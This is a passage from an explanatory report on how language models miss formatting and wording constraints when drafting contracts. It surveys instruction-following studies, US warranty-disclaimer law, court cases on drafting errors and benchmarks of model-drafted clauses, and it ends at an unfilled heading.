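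On the original prompts, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B followed the formatting instruction 86–89% of the time. Each of the added tasks lowered compliance, by between 1 and 21 percentage points. DeepSeek's compliance fell the most, from 89% to 69% with five arithmetic problems. But o4-mini complied more often with five problems (82%) than with three (71%).

How much compliance fell depended heavily on the type of instruction. With one arithmetic problem added, DeepSeek's compliance fell by 50 points on instructions to end with a set phrase and by 44 on instructions to write a certain number of bullet points. For the other two models, these drops were between 11 and 17 points. Compliance with instructions to write in capital letters fell by 17 to 22 points across the three models, while compliance with word limits and bans on certain words barely changed. Each type had only six prompts,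 so the general pattern is more reliable than any single figure.

Mittal hypothesizes that a demanding task dominates the model's internal state, so the formatting instruction has less influence on each new token. A ban on commas applies at every token, while a required closing phrase matters only once, long after the model has read the instruction. Adding a prominent reminder raised compliance to 90–100%, which fits the hypothesis. But the prompts with reminders also left out the original writing task, which made them easier in another way.

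Models probably break some rules simply because the prompt doesn't make clear which parts of the response the rules cover. Mittal read 187 responses that got the added task right but broke a formatting rule the model had followed before. Mittal classified about nine in ten of them as following the rule in one part of the response but not in another. One model, told to end its response with "Peace!", ended a rap that way and then summarized the news article underneath. Another put quotation marks around a speech but not around the trivia answer below it. A person might well have read these prompts the same way. The same ambiguity can arise when a lawyer asks for a clause in bold and a short explanatory note.

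Formatting instructions may also make the main task harder. The model o4-mini averaged 93% accuracy on single questions (trivia, multiple choice and arithmetic) without a formatting instruction, but 27% on sets of three arithmetic problems with one. Some of the fall may come from the harder questions. The model also scored 54% on sets of five, which is hard to explain if the extra work alone caused the drop. The other two models scored 64% and 77% on sets of three, compared with averages of 94% and 88% on single questions. Formatting instructions plausibly reduce accuracy, but these figures don't establish by how much.

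### Do constraints interfere with each other?

Each constraint could bring its own separate chance of failure, or constraints could interfere with each other, so that meeting one makes another harder to meet. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for interference in 4,000 prompts for marketing emails, product reviews, help pages and staff memos. Each prompt had between one and 20 constraints, drawn from a pool of 21. For each pair of constraints, the researchers calculated a correlation, which is negative if a model tends to miss one constraint when it meets the other.

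The clearest conflict was between using required keywords and reaching a target readability score. All five open-weight models showed it, with correlations between −0.28 and −0.34. The two requirements conflicted because the readability formula penalizes long words and some of the keywords were long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no notable conflict. In three of the open-weight models, required keywords also conflicted with forbidden ones, but the researchers drew both lists from the same five terms for each product, so the prompts may have caused part of this conflict.

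Mittal found another conflict, between a word limit and a fixed number of bullet points. Models met this pair of constraints 15 to 22 percentage points less often than an average pair.

These results are compatible with Vasileva's finding that failures are nearly independent. Two constraints conflict when they require opposite changes to the same feature of the text, and few randomly chosen pairs do that. Accumulation therefore probably explains most failures, and real conflicts explain a few. Legal and technical prompts may contain more conflicts than prompts with randomly chosen constraints, because a word limit leaves less room for everything the document has to include.

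Purpura and colleagues' scoring may also miss some failures. A response passes if it meets a constraint at least halfway, so one that includes half the required keywords counts as compliant.

Studies disagree about whether the order of constraints matters. In IFScale, models made more errors on words late in the list. This effect was almost absent on short lists, peaked at 150 to 200 keywords and faded beyond 300. Purpura and colleagues found that the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models favored constraints near the start, while Mixtral, Gemini and Claude favored later ones. *Order Matters* (2025) reports that models do best when the hard constraints come first and the easy ones last. It also reports that models follow a constraint better when they give it more attention, but this correlation doesn't show that attention is the cause. In Vasileva's test, with up to twelve constraints, position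 made almost no difference.

The studies used different models and lists of different lengths, which may explain much of the disagreement. For a prompt with eight constraints, reordering them is unlikely to help much, and an order that works for one model may not work for another.

### The most fragile constraints in the warranty disclaimer

None of these researchers tested the warranty prompt from the first section. The ratings below are inferences from the closest evidence.

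| Constraint | Closest evidence | Likely fragility |
|---|---|---|
| Only "Seller" and "Goods" | Translation systems miss glossary terms, and bans fail most often on the most natural word | High |
| Four subclauses | Instructions for a fixed number of bullet points suffer during other tasks and conflict with word limits | High |
| Conspicuous text | Models often drop capital letters when they have a second task | Medium to high |
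| "Shall" for duties, "may" for permissions | No direct test, but the rule applies in every sentence, like a fixed term | Medium |
| Exception for fraud | No direct test, but it competes with the word limit for space | Uncertain |
| Correct reference to Section 9.2 | No direct test, and it depends on the attached contract | Uncertain |
| At most 150 words | Most models handle upper limits well | Low |
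| The word "merchantability" | Models include nearly all the words on a short list | Low |

Defined terms are probably the easiest requirement to miss, because "Products" is a natural word in a warranty clause and the model has to avoid it at every mention. Writing four subclauses is easy in itself, but other constraints can change the count. For example, the model may add a fifth subclause for the fraud exception or merge two to save words. The model is most likely to drop the conspicuous formatting when the same request also asks for something else, such as a note explaining the clause.

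"Products" is therefore the more typical of the two errors in the invented disclaimer. Leaving out "merchantability" should be rarer, but even a low rate matters to someone who drafts many contracts. If a model includes the word 98% of the time, one disclaimer in fifty will lack it.

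## What can a missed constraint do to a contract?

A seller whose disclaimer lacks the word "merchantability" may still owe the buyer the warranty its lawyer meant to exclude. The rule comes from the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law on commercial dealings that US states have enacted with local changes. Under section 2-316(2), published in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 2-316*, language that excludes the implied warranty of merchantability "must mention merchantability" and, in a written contract, must also be conspicuous. An exclusion of the implied warranty of fitness for a particular purpose, a promise that the goods suit the buyer's special use, must be in writing and conspicuous but needs no particular word.

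The invented disclaimer from the first section is in bold type and mentions fitness, so it probably excludes the warranty of fitness. But it uses only the word "quality" to refer to merchantability.

The seller has a second argument under section 2-316(3). Unless the circumstances indicate otherwise, a seller can exclude all implied warranties with expressions like "as is" or "with all faults", or with other language that makes plain to an ordinary buyer that there is no implied warranty. The invented clause disclaims "all implied warranties", which the seller would say is plain enough.

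A court may uphold a warranty disclaimer that omits the word "merchantability". The Indiana Lawyer's *COA upholds summary judgment for maker, seller of destroyed farm equipment* reports on an insurer that paid for a farm family's property damage and then sued the maker and the dealer. The insurer argued that the purchase orders had to contain that word to disclaim the warranty. The Indiana Court of Appeals disagreed and held that their wording was enough. A seller that omits the word won't always lose, but the omission gives the buyer something to sue over, and these companies had to defend their wording through an appeal.

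Adding "as is" would be a poor fix for the invented contract. A model might add it to make the clause sound stronger, but it would conflict with the preceding section, 9.2, which promises to repair or replace defective goods. Under section 2-316(1), courts read a warranty and a disclaimer as consistent where they reasonably can, and where they can't, they enforce the warranty over the disclaimer.

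The required words also vary by jurisdiction. Under the Osage Nation's *Exclusion or modification of warranties*, a disclaimer of merchantability in a consumer contract must include a fixed sentence about the seller's responsibility for the quality of the goods. A model could meet all eight constraints in the warranty prompt and still draft a defective consumer disclaimer there, because the lawyer asked for the wrong words.

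### Conspicuous text and prescribed type

Section 1-201(b)(10) of the UCC defines "conspicuous", and a court decides whether a term meets the definition. According to JD Supra's *On Being Conspicuous*, the older definition gave examples of how to make a term conspicuous, such as contrasting type, font or color. The 2022 amendments replaced the examples with a "totality of the circumstances" test, which the Oklahoma Bar Journal describes as a case-by-case assessment.

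In a state that has adopted the amendments, then, a drafter can't rely on copying an example from the statute. Bold type still helps. The Indiana Court of Appeals (2019) sided with a seller whose disclaimers were in bold, partly in capitals, and named both merchantability and fitness. Ken Adams, a specialist in contract drafting, notes in Adams Drafting's *Excluding the Warranty of Title in Sales of Goods* that capitals aren't essential, and he put a sample disclaimer in bold italics instead.

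Formatting can also be lost after the model drafts a clause, such as when someone copies bold text from a chat window into another program. And a bold disclaimer doesn't stand out if the whole contract is in bold.

California Code of Civil Procedure § 1295 leaves much less to judgment. It covers contracts for medical services that send malpractice disputes to arbitration, a private alternative to a trial. The arbitration clause must be the first article of the contract and use the statute's wording, which FindLaw reproduces. A notice must appear immediately before the patient's signature line, "in at least 10-point bold red type". Its 38 fixed words, which the California Supreme Court quotes in *Ruiz v. Podolsky*, warn patients that they are giving up their right to a jury or court trial and refer them to Article 1.

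That makes seven constraints: the wording and position of the clause, the wording and position of the notice, and the size, weight and color of the type. A program could check all of them. But a chatbot that answers in Markdown, the simple markup many chatbots use for bold type and headings, can't set the size or color of type. Standard Markdown has no code for either, so somebody has to add them in a word processor.

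A contract that follows § 1295 is protected from attack as unconscionable or otherwise improper. The California Court of Appeal (1980) explained that the contract must contain the prominent notice in the statutory language to get that protection. If a model rewrites the notice in friendlier English, patients may understand it better, but the clinic has to defend the clause without the protection.

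### "Products" for "Goods" and "may" for "shall"

The risk here comes from the contract's own definitions; no statute requires a seller to call the goods "Goods". For example, the contract might define "Goods" as "the pumps and spare parts listed in Schedule 1" but never define "Products".

| Version | Wording | What it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| As the lawyer asked | Seller shall repair or replace defective Goods. | Seller has to repair or replace any pump or spare part in Schedule 1 that is defective. |
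| With the wrong term | Seller shall repair or replace defective Products. | The same, or only the pumps, because a spare part is arguably not a product in its own right. |
| With the wrong verb | Seller may repair or replace defective Goods. | Seller has to do one or the other and can choose which, or Seller is free to do neither. |

The same mistake can hurt either party, depending on where the model makes it. The narrow reading of "Products" helps the seller in the repair clause but the buyer in the disclaimer, since the buyer could argue that Section 9.3 excludes the implied warranties only for pumps and not for spare parts.

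In *Glenn Thomas v. Valpo Motors Inc* (2025), the Indiana Supreme Court went through the usual steps for choosing between readings of a contract. A court reads the contract as a whole and tries to give every word some effect. If the terms are clear, it enforces their plain and ordinary meaning. If they are ambiguous, it can consider outside evidence of what the parties meant, and it generally interprets any remaining ambiguity against the party who drafted the document. If a contract uses both "Goods" and "Products" for the same thing, a judge trying to give every word some effect has a reason to look for a difference between them.

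The case depended on a loose use of the word "warranty". In late 2019, Bernadette O'Malley bought a used 2007 Dodge Caliber from the dealer Valpo Motors. A form called the Buyers Guide stated that the dealer was selling the car "AS IS". The longer Sales Agreement also disclaimed all warranties, unless the seller extended a written warranty or service contract within 90 days. Under that agreement, the Buyers Guide would override any contrary provisions in it.

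That day O'Malley also bought a service contract administered by a company called Wynn's. Someone wrote on the Buyers Guide, just under the heading for dealer warranties, that the customer had purchased a "Wynn's warranty". About a month later the car broke down, and a repair shop concluded that it wasn't worth fixing.

The trial court and the Court of Appeals ruled for the dealer. The Indiana Supreme Court agreed that the Buyers Guide controlled, but found it ambiguous. Under its printed text, implied warranties might give buyers additional rights if they bought a service contract within 90 days, and the handwritten note recorded such a purchase and called it a warranty. The dealer offered no outside evidence to explain the ambiguity. The court construed the guide against the dealer and held that the disclaimer had failed. It did not decide whether the dealer had had a reasonable opportunity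 to fix the problem.

The case closely parallels the "Products" error, although "warranty" wasn't a formally defined term as "Goods" is, and nobody has suggested that a model wrote any of the text. "As is" is one of the safest phrases in US sales law, yet a few inconsistent words elsewhere on the same form helped defeat it.

### Commas, lists and a drafting manual

The best-known US dispute over list punctuation concerns a statute, but judges apply much the same reasoning to contracts. Maine's overtime law exempts the "canning, processing, preserving, freezing, drying, marketing, storing, packing for shipment or distribution" of produce, meat and fish products, and perishable foods. In *O'Connor v. Oakhurst Dairy* (2017), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit had to decide whether this exemption covered a dairy's delivery drivers.

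The drivers distributed dairy products but didn't pack them. Oakhurst, the dairy, read the list as ending with two separate activities, "packing for shipment" and "distribution", which would deny the drivers overtime pay. The drivers read it as ending with one activity, packing for either shipment or distribution. A comma after "shipment" would have settled the matter in the dairy's favor.

Oakhurst explained the missing comma by pointing to Maine's legislative drafting manual, which tells drafters not to put a comma before the last item in a series, and to Maine statutes, which consistently leave it out. The dairy also pointed out that "or" normally comes before the last item in a list, but on the drivers' reading the last item was "packing", which had no conjunction before it. It also argued that "shipment" and "distribution" meant the same thing, so "packing for shipment or distribution"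 would be redundant.

The drivers replied that shipment meant handing goods to an outside carrier, while distribution meant delivering them in-house. The judges found it odd that the legislature would use two different words if it meant one thing. A buyer could make the same argument about "Goods" and "Products". The drivers also noted that the word for every clearly exempt activity ended in "-ing", while "shipment" and "distribution" did not. And the manual's rule against the comma included a warning: "Be careful if an item in the series is modified". That warning applied here because "for shipment" modified "packing".

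The court found neither reading fully satisfying, and the law's purpose and history didn't settle the question. By default, Maine courts read ambiguous wage laws liberally in workers' favor, so the court adopted the drivers' reading and reversed the lower court's judgment for the dairy.

The drafting manual may be the most useful part of this case for prompt writers. "No comma before the last item" is an ordinary house-style constraint that a program could easily check. A model that followed it perfectly would reproduce the Maine problem in any similar list, unless the prompt also included the manual's warning, which takes judgment to apply. *It's Not the Oxford Comma, It's the Ambiguity* argues that using or omitting this comma doesn't by itself create ambiguity, and that the comma is no substitute for careful drafting. That seems right as a general rule, although the comma would have been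 enough in the Maine list.

A format constraint would have worked too. The statute puts the three kinds of food in a numbered list but leaves the activities in running text. If the drafters had also numbered the activities, they would have had to decide whether "distribution" got its own line. When a lawyer asks for a numbered list and the model returns a paragraph, the change may remove the numbering that fixed the meaning, even if it looks cosmetic.

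### How a word limit can push out an exception

Suppose a lawyer wants a cap on the seller's liability in at most 25 words, and the full version would be:

> Seller's total liability under this contract shall not exceed the price of the Goods. This limit does not apply to fraud or to death or personal injury caused by Seller's negligence.

That is 31 words. A model could get under the limit by ending the first sentence with "except in cases of fraud" and deleting the second. The resulting 19 words would pass a search for "fraud", but they change the deal in the seller's favor by dropping the exception for death and injury. The model could also meet the limit by writing "except for fraud, death or personal injury". That version has 21 words and keeps all three exceptions, but it changes the deal in the buyer's favor. It drops the condition about negligence, so the seller's liability is now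 uncapped for injuries that weren't its fault.

The model is more likely to omit the exception than exceed the limit. As the previous section explained, models meet upper limits on length well. A missing exception is also harder to spot than a draft that runs over, because it leaves no gap in the text. A lawyer who needs the 25-word limit should therefore say which content has priority. Dropping the limit is usually simpler, since few contracts need one for a liability clause.

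Shortening a term can also create a second version of it. In the Valpo case, the short Buyers Guide disclaimed warranties without exception, while the Sales Agreement had its "unless" clause. The court needed the agreement's conflict clause to decide which version applied. A company that asks a model for a one-page summary of its terms could end up with the same problem, though nothing in the judgment indicates that a word limit caused the difference in Valpo.

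### Will a court correct the mistake?

Judges know that people make drafting mistakes, and not every slip does serious harm. If a contract says "Products" once and "Goods" everywhere else, and nothing in the deal makes a second meaning plausible, a court reading the whole document will probably treat the two words as the same. A misspelled name is unlikely to matter.

Courts can go further and change a written contract to fix a mistake that both parties share. This remedy is called rectification, or reformation in the US. Wang (2024), in *Prompts and Large Language Models*, discusses how it might apply to model-drafted contracts, mainly under Australian law. It would be well suited to a case where both sides had agreed that the seller must repair defective pumps, but the model wrote "may".

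It helps less when only one side was mistaken. In the warranty example, the seller's lawyer asked for "merchantability" and didn't notice that it was missing. The buyer read the clause as written and may have had no view about what it should contain, so the seller would struggle to show that the two sides had agreed on a different text.

A court may also strike out an unenforceable provision and enforce the rest of the contract, as the lawyer Alan Walter explains in *When a Contract Goes Too Far, Will a Court Fix It?* (2026). Under the strict version, known as the blue-pencil rule, a court can delete words but can't add or rewrite any. Walter's example is a ban on competition in "New Jersey, New York and the United States", which a court might save by deleting the last four words. If a five-year ban is too long, a court following this rule can't shorten it and can only delete the whole ban.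 New Jersey and New York are more flexible about enforcing part of a provision, so the outcome depends on the state.

The blue-pencil rule suits clauses that contain too much, but models that miss constraints often leave something out. A court can't restore an exception for personal injury by crossing out words, so if the cap is unenforceable without that exception, the seller could lose the whole cap. Contracts often include a severability clause, meant to keep the rest of the contract in force if one provision fails, but Walter notes that the clause is only evidence of what the parties wanted and doesn't bind the court.

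A missed constraint is hardest to repair when a statute requires particular words. The clearest recent example is a civil wedding in the Dutch city of Zwolle on April 19, 2025. The couple had a friend officiate and asked him to keep it light. Dutch law requires couples to declare that they accept each other as spouses and will fulfil the legal duties of marriage. According to Arab News' *Dutch couple's marriage annulled due to ChatGPT speech* (2026), the friend instead asked them about things like supporting and teasing each other, and pronounced them "not only husband and wife, but above all a team". The couple argued in court that they had intended to marry, regardless of the wording. In January 2026 the court ruled that the marriage was invalid because they hadn't made the required declaration.

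The court's ruling attributes the text to ChatGPT, but the couple dispute this. NL Times' *Couple denies using ChatGPT for wedding ceremony after court annuls marriage* (2026) reports their account that the friend wrote the text himself and only asked ChatGPT whether it was legally valid. A municipal registrar who supervised the ceremony also decided not to intervene. An official later discovered the omission from an audio recording.

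The Zwolle wedding ruling has no authority over US contracts, but it shows why good evidence of intention may not be enough, since nobody doubted what the couple wanted. The UCC's rules on disclaimers similarly exist to protect the buyer from unfair surprise, as the Indiana Supreme Court noted, so a seller probably can't satisfy them by proving that its lawyer meant to include the missing word. The seller's better argument is that the words in the contract meet section 2-316(3).

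### The prompt as evidence

A lawyer who drafts by hand seldom leaves a written list of what each clause had to contain. A prompt is such a list and could be useful in a dispute. The warranty prompt, for example, states that the clause must use only the terms "Seller" and "Goods", so anyone who read it would see at once that "Products" was a mistake.

The main obstacle is the parol evidence rule, which restricts using outside material, such as earlier negotiations, to change or interpret a written contract. Wang considers how Australian courts might apply the rule differently depending on who saw the prompts.

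| Who saw the prompts | How a court might use them, according to Wang |
|---|---|
| Only one side | Not to interpret the contract, but possibly to correct a shared mistake |
| Both sides, who didn't attach them to the contract | To resolve an ambiguity, as part of the background known to both, or to correct a shared mistake |
| Both sides, who attached them as a schedule | To interpret the contract, because they are part of it |

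Most drafting prompts belong in the first row because law firms rarely show them to the other side. A private prompt shows only what one party had in mind, so the seller's lawyer couldn't use it to prove what "Products" meant.

Even prompts that both sides approved would be of limited use when the model misses a constraint. The finished text then contradicts the prompts, and Wang expects that a court would probably treat the finished text as the whole contract. If the prompt uses "shall" and the clause uses "may", the clause would normally prevail unless it is ambiguous or the parties can show a shared mistake. The wording in the "may repair or replace" example is arguably ambiguous enough for a court to consider the prompt.

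Wang recommends that lawyers keep their prompts in case of a dispute, and suggests that parties could agree on the prompts and attach them to the contract. Keeping prompts seems sensible, but attaching them is riskier because the contract then contains two statements of the same deal. The Buyers Guide and the Sales Agreement caused trouble in this way, even though a clause ranked them. Parties who attach a prompt would at least need to say which document prevails.

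Courts have already considered chatbot records for other purposes. In March 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery found that the chief executive of Krafton, a South Korean video game publisher, had followed ChatGPT's guidance in breaching a $500 million acquisition agreement. Alston & Bird's *Your AI Chats May Be Used Against You* describes the case as one of a growing number in which chatbot records have been used as evidence against users. But those records concerned what Krafton did under the contract, and the court did not consider what a model-written clause means.

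### Who is the drafter of a model-written clause?

No court seems to have answered that question yet. In *When AI Becomes a Drafter of Contracts*, the lawyer Todd Janzen looked for decisions interpreting a contract drafted solely by AI and found none. Such contracts may well have reached court unnoticed, since a contract doesn't normally record how it was written and the parties may have no reason to mention it.

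A few disputes come close to addressing this question. Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026) reports that a California business owner sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT helped get confidentiality agreements wrong. The suit concerns OpenAI's responsibility for the advice, and its claims are so far only allegations. In China, a chatbot promised a user 100,000 yuan if its information turned out to be wrong, which it did. City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000, court says it doesn't have to pay* reports that a court rejected the user's claim because an AI can't make a legally recognized expression of intent. The chatbot itself made that promise, whereas a contract that two companies sign expresses the companies' intent, no matter who or what wrote it.

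Courts construe ambiguity against the drafter, but Janzen notes that this rule is hard to apply when a model drafts the contract, because a court can't ask the model what it meant and the model isn't a party. Janzen suggests that courts might treat the person who entered the prompts as the drafter. That would differ little from existing practice. In the Valpo case, the court construed the Buyers Guide against the dealer without asking who had composed the printed form or written the note on it.

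If courts take that step, ambiguities like "Products" will usually count against a seller who uses a model to write its standard terms, just as they would if the seller wrote them by hand. The rule would be harder to apply when both sides prompt the same model together, because neither is more clearly the drafter.

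## How good are model-drafted contracts when they are tested?

Few tests have measured how well models draft contracts, and most of them grade a draft's overall quality instead of checking it against each requirement in the prompt. Guha, Zhang and colleagues note in *There is no free benchmark* that "little information exists" on how well the most widely marketed legal AI tools perform. The existing tests show reasonably well how often a draft needs fixing, but are much less reliable for estimating how often a missed requirement is the cause.

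### Lawyers and AI tools on the same 30 tasks

The most direct comparison with human drafters is *Benchmarking Humans & AI in Contract Drafting*, published in September 2025 by LegalBenchmarks.ai, a community project of lawyers and AI specialists. According to the legal technology site LawNext, the project took 30 drafting tasks from practicing lawyers and gave them to 13 AI tools and a group of in-house commercial lawyers with an average of ten years' experience. Six of the tools were general ones such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and seven were built for lawyers. The project assessed 450 outputs in total.

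| Drafter | Share of first drafts rated reliable |
|---|---|
| Best AI tool (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 73.3% |
| Best lawyer | 70% |
| AI tools, average | 57% |
| Lawyers, average | 56.7% |
| Weakest AI tool | 44% |

If each completed all 30 tasks, the best tool wrote only one more reliable draft than the best lawyer, 22 compared with 21. The tools built for lawyers were no more reliable than the general ones.

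"Reliable" covers more than following instructions. *How Legalbenchmarks.ai Built a Domain-Specific AI Benchmark*, by HumanSignal, whose software the project used for grading, lists three pass/fail criteria. A draft had to follow directions "without silent assumptions", get all material facts right, and apply the correct legal principles and terminology. A silent assumption might be choosing New York law, without telling the user, when the prompt named no state. Because the reliability rate combines all three criteria, a failed draft may have missed an instruction, misstated a fact or got the law wrong.

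Two of the examples LawNext describes involve missed requirements. One task asked for a penalty clause with a rate of 10%. Every AI tool reproduced the figure, but one lawyer wrote "9%". Another task required the drafter to combine a template, a term sheet and some emails, and part of the information about the parties was in a screenshot. The human lawyer extracted all of it, but every AI draft had incomplete or inaccurate company details. Two examples can't establish a pattern, but the models did better here with a number stated in the task than with information they had to find themselves.

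The project also reports that lawyers missed legal risks that the tools caught. On high-risk tasks, the legal products added explicit warnings to 83% of their outputs and the general tools to 55%, while the lawyers added none. One such risk was a penalty clause that might be unenforceable under New York law. The comparison may be a little unfair to the lawyers, since someone asked for a clause may notice a risk and return only the clause. An unrequested warning could also break an instruction to return nothing else.

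Two LLM judges graded each draft. Lawyers settled disagreements between the judges but otherwise made only spot checks, so an error that both judges made could easily have gone unnoticed. The selection of tools may also make AI drafting look somewhat better than it is. Artificial Lawyer's *AI Tools Sometimes Better Than Human Lawyers* mentions that some vendors withdrew after taking part, or did not want to be named.

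The tasks were of junior to middling difficulty, and the tools ran on 2025 models. RedlineBench, a test published by the company micro1, provides some newer evidence on harder work. In it, models negotiate a software contract over four turns by editing the other side's text. Anthropic's Fable 5 edited most like attorneys, but micro1 concludes that current models remain well short of attorneys in both drafting precision and commercial judgment.

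### Five levels of risk and the maximum-severity rule

Narayanan and Singh (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, ran a much larger test with less human involvement. They used four small, inexpensive models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each prompt asked for one of 22 types of clause, for a contract between businesses, with consumers or with governments, and targeted one of 34 failure modes, such as an omitted exception or a wrongly assumed jurisdiction. This made 2,244 combinations per model.

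Other models then scored each clause from 1 to 5 on nine dimensions, including legal soundness, completeness, risk allocation and formal drafting quality. A score of 1 means ready to use, and 5 means void, illegal or otherwise severely defective. The clause's overall risk level is its worst score on any dimension:

$$R(x)=\max_{d}\, s_d(x)$$

Here $s_d(x)$ is the score of clause $x$ on dimension $d$. Narayanan and Singh call this the Max Severity Principle.

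Suppose a model drafts a liability cap that is clear, well organized and suited to the deal, but omits a fraud exception that the cap needs to be enforceable. It scores 1 on eight dimensions and 4 on legal soundness, for an average of $12/9$, or about 1.3, which looks nearly ready to use. A second clause has small flaws and scores 2 on all nine dimensions, so its average is 2. Averaging would therefore rank the unenforceable cap above the second clause. The maximum-severity rule places the cap at Level 4 and the second clause at Level 2.

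As with the task-level pass rate, a single failure decides the result, but the maximum-severity rule also distinguishes small failures from large ones.

| Level | Meaning | Clauses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-ready | 2,120 | 23.9% |
| 2 | Generally safe | 1,493 | 16.8% |
| 3 | Ambiguous or risk-prone | 3,222 | 36.3% |
| 4 | Problematic or potentially unenforceable | 2,027 | 22.9% |
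| 5 | Highly dangerous or litigious | 7 | Under 0.1% |

About three clauses in five were at Level 3 or worse. Quality varied widely between models, with 42.6% of GPT-5.4 Nano's clauses production-ready, compared with 9.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's. Consumer contracts had the largest share of Level 4 clauses, at 27.2%. Many defects were omissions in text that reads smoothly. For example, Qwen 3.5 Flash wrote that "disputes shall be resolved appropriately between the parties" but named no governing law, court or arbitration procedure.

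Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The table's counts and the conclusion both give a total of 8,869 clauses, but the results section gives 8,956. The difference of 87 hardly matters, because the production-ready share would be between 23.7% and 24.6% whichever category those clauses belonged to. The paper also reports that 47.9% of GPT-5.4 Nano's consumer clauses were production-ready, but averages elsewhere in the paper imply about 37%.

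The choice of models is a bigger limit. Narayanan and Singh tested lightweight models that companies might build into high-volume drafting tools, but a law firm working on an important contract would probably use a stronger one. The 23.9% figure is therefore not an estimate for the best models available in late 2026.

The grading is the other weak point. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B did most of it, and people reviewed only about 10% of the outputs. Each model scored a clause, then they ranked one another's assessments anonymously, and the top-ranked assessment became the official one. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was also one of the four drafters, but it can't have gained much from grading, since it had the fewest production-ready clauses.

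The maximum-severity rule also makes grading errors matter more, because one wrong score can change a clause's level. If a grader had a 5% chance of wrongly scoring a sound clause 3 or worse on each of the nine dimensions, and these errors were independent, about 37% of sound clauses would be rated Level 3 or worse ($1-0.95^9$). One of the dimensions is whether the output stays stable when the prompt varies, which seems hard to judge from a single clause. It was also among the dimensions on which the models scored worst. Some of the Level 3 and Level 4 ratings may therefore reflect grading errors rather than poor drafting.

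### Can models find errors planted in a contract?

A model that can't notice a defect is not much use as a grader. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find flaws that another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had planted in real US commercial contracts, producing more than 7,500 altered versions. The models being tested did not draft anything. (The project is separate from Narayanan and Singh's scheme for classifying prompts, which is also called CLAUSE.)

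There were five kinds of planted flaws: ambiguous wording, omitted terms, misused terminology, structural flaws such as broken cross-references, and contradictions. Each came in two versions, one that conflicted with the rest of the contract and one that conflicted with the law. The omissions and misused terms resemble the two errors in the invented warranty disclaimer, the missing "merchantability" and the stray "Products".

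In the simplest task, the models only had to answer yes or no to whether a contract contained a discrepancy. On one of the two collections of contracts, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered yes for 91% of those where a misused term conflicted with the rest of the text, but its overall accuracy was only 48%. The published scores imply that about half the contracts were unaltered and that the model answered yes for about 95% of those too, so its answers would not help a lawyer tell which contracts had discrepancies. Answering yes every time would have given an accuracy of 50%.

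On the same contracts, Llama 3.3 70B was right 40% of the time and GPT-4o mini 32%. Llama 3.3 70B was also one of Narayanan and Singh's three graders, which is a reason to trust their risk levels less, although scoring a single clause is easier than searching a whole contract. Both scores are strangely far below the 50% that guessing would give. The researchers gave the models both the original and the altered contract for this task, and the models may have misinterpreted what to judge.

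Roy Choudhury and colleagues also asked the models to locate the flaws and explain them. LLM judges gave the explanations around 4 out of 5 for clarity but mostly between 1.5 and 2.5 for completeness. When a flaw conflicted with the law, the models named the right law less than 14% of the time. All four models are now old, and current ones may do much better. Drafts can also be clear but incomplete, which makes missed constraints hard to see.

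### Missed instructions or weak legal judgment?

These results are little evidence of how well models follow instructions about word limits, fixed terms or required words. In Narayanan and Singh's test, the only formatting instruction was to return just the text of the clause. The typical defect was missing legal content, such as an exception to a liability cap or a procedure for resolving disputes. A competent lawyer would often include that content unasked, so a model may leave it out because its legal knowledge is weak, even if it followed every explicit instruction.

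In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India*, Hemrajani (2025) used a prompt with strict format constraints. Five models and a lawyer with one year's experience each drafted a consumer complaint for a client who fell ill after finding an insect in a restaurant drink. The complaint had to follow a template from India's Consumer Protection Act and could not use headings or bullet points. Fifty law students scored the drafts for helpfulness, accuracy and comprehensiveness without knowing that a human had written one of them.

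Claude 3 scored highest and the lawyer was a close second, with averages of around 3.9 out of 5. ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini and Llama 2 mostly scored between 3.2 and 3.6. The students did not score whether a draft followed the prompt, and at least one of their comments, which faulted Llama 2's complaint for "missing crucial headings", conflicts with the prompt's ban on headings. A draft can evidently lose marks for following an instruction, so a high quality rating is poor evidence that a model met its constraints. The models date from April 2024, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

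*Ready Jurist One* (Jia, Yue and colleagues, 2025), a study of Chinese court documents, separates format from substance most clearly. Models interviewed a simulated client and then drafted either a complaint or a defense to one. One score measured whether the required parts of the document were present, in order and correctly labeled, and another measured whether their content was right.

| Model | Complaint, format | Complaint, content | Defense, format | Defense, content |
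|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9 | 89.9 | 45.4 | 84.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8 | 89.2 | 38.7 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.9 | 84.5 | 32.3 | 62.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 84.7 | 63.6 | 57.2 | 76.3 |

GPT-4o got most of the content of its complaints right but often put it in the wrong structure. DeepSeek-V3 had the opposite problem. On defenses, 14 of the 15 general-purpose models scored higher for content than for format. A program checked the format by exact matching, so some format failures may come from headings that differed from the required label in ways a judge would ignore.

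The two scores can differ by 30 points or more in either direction, so a single quality score can't show which kind of failure a draft has. But complaints and defenses are not contracts, and none of the studies above gave models a contract clause with a checklist like the one in the warranty prompt and then scored the checklist separately from the law. LegalBenchmarks.ai came closest by making instruction compliance one of its three criteria. For now, estimates of how often models miss constraints in contracts must rely mostly on the general tests described earlier.

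A suitable experiment would not be difficult to run. Researchers could give the warranty prompt to several models a few hundred times. A program would check the word limit, the subclauses and the required words, and lawyers would judge the rest without seeing the program's results. The researchers could then count how many drafts were legally sound but missed an instruction, and how many followed every instruction but were legally weak.

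### Don't lawyers make the same mistakes?

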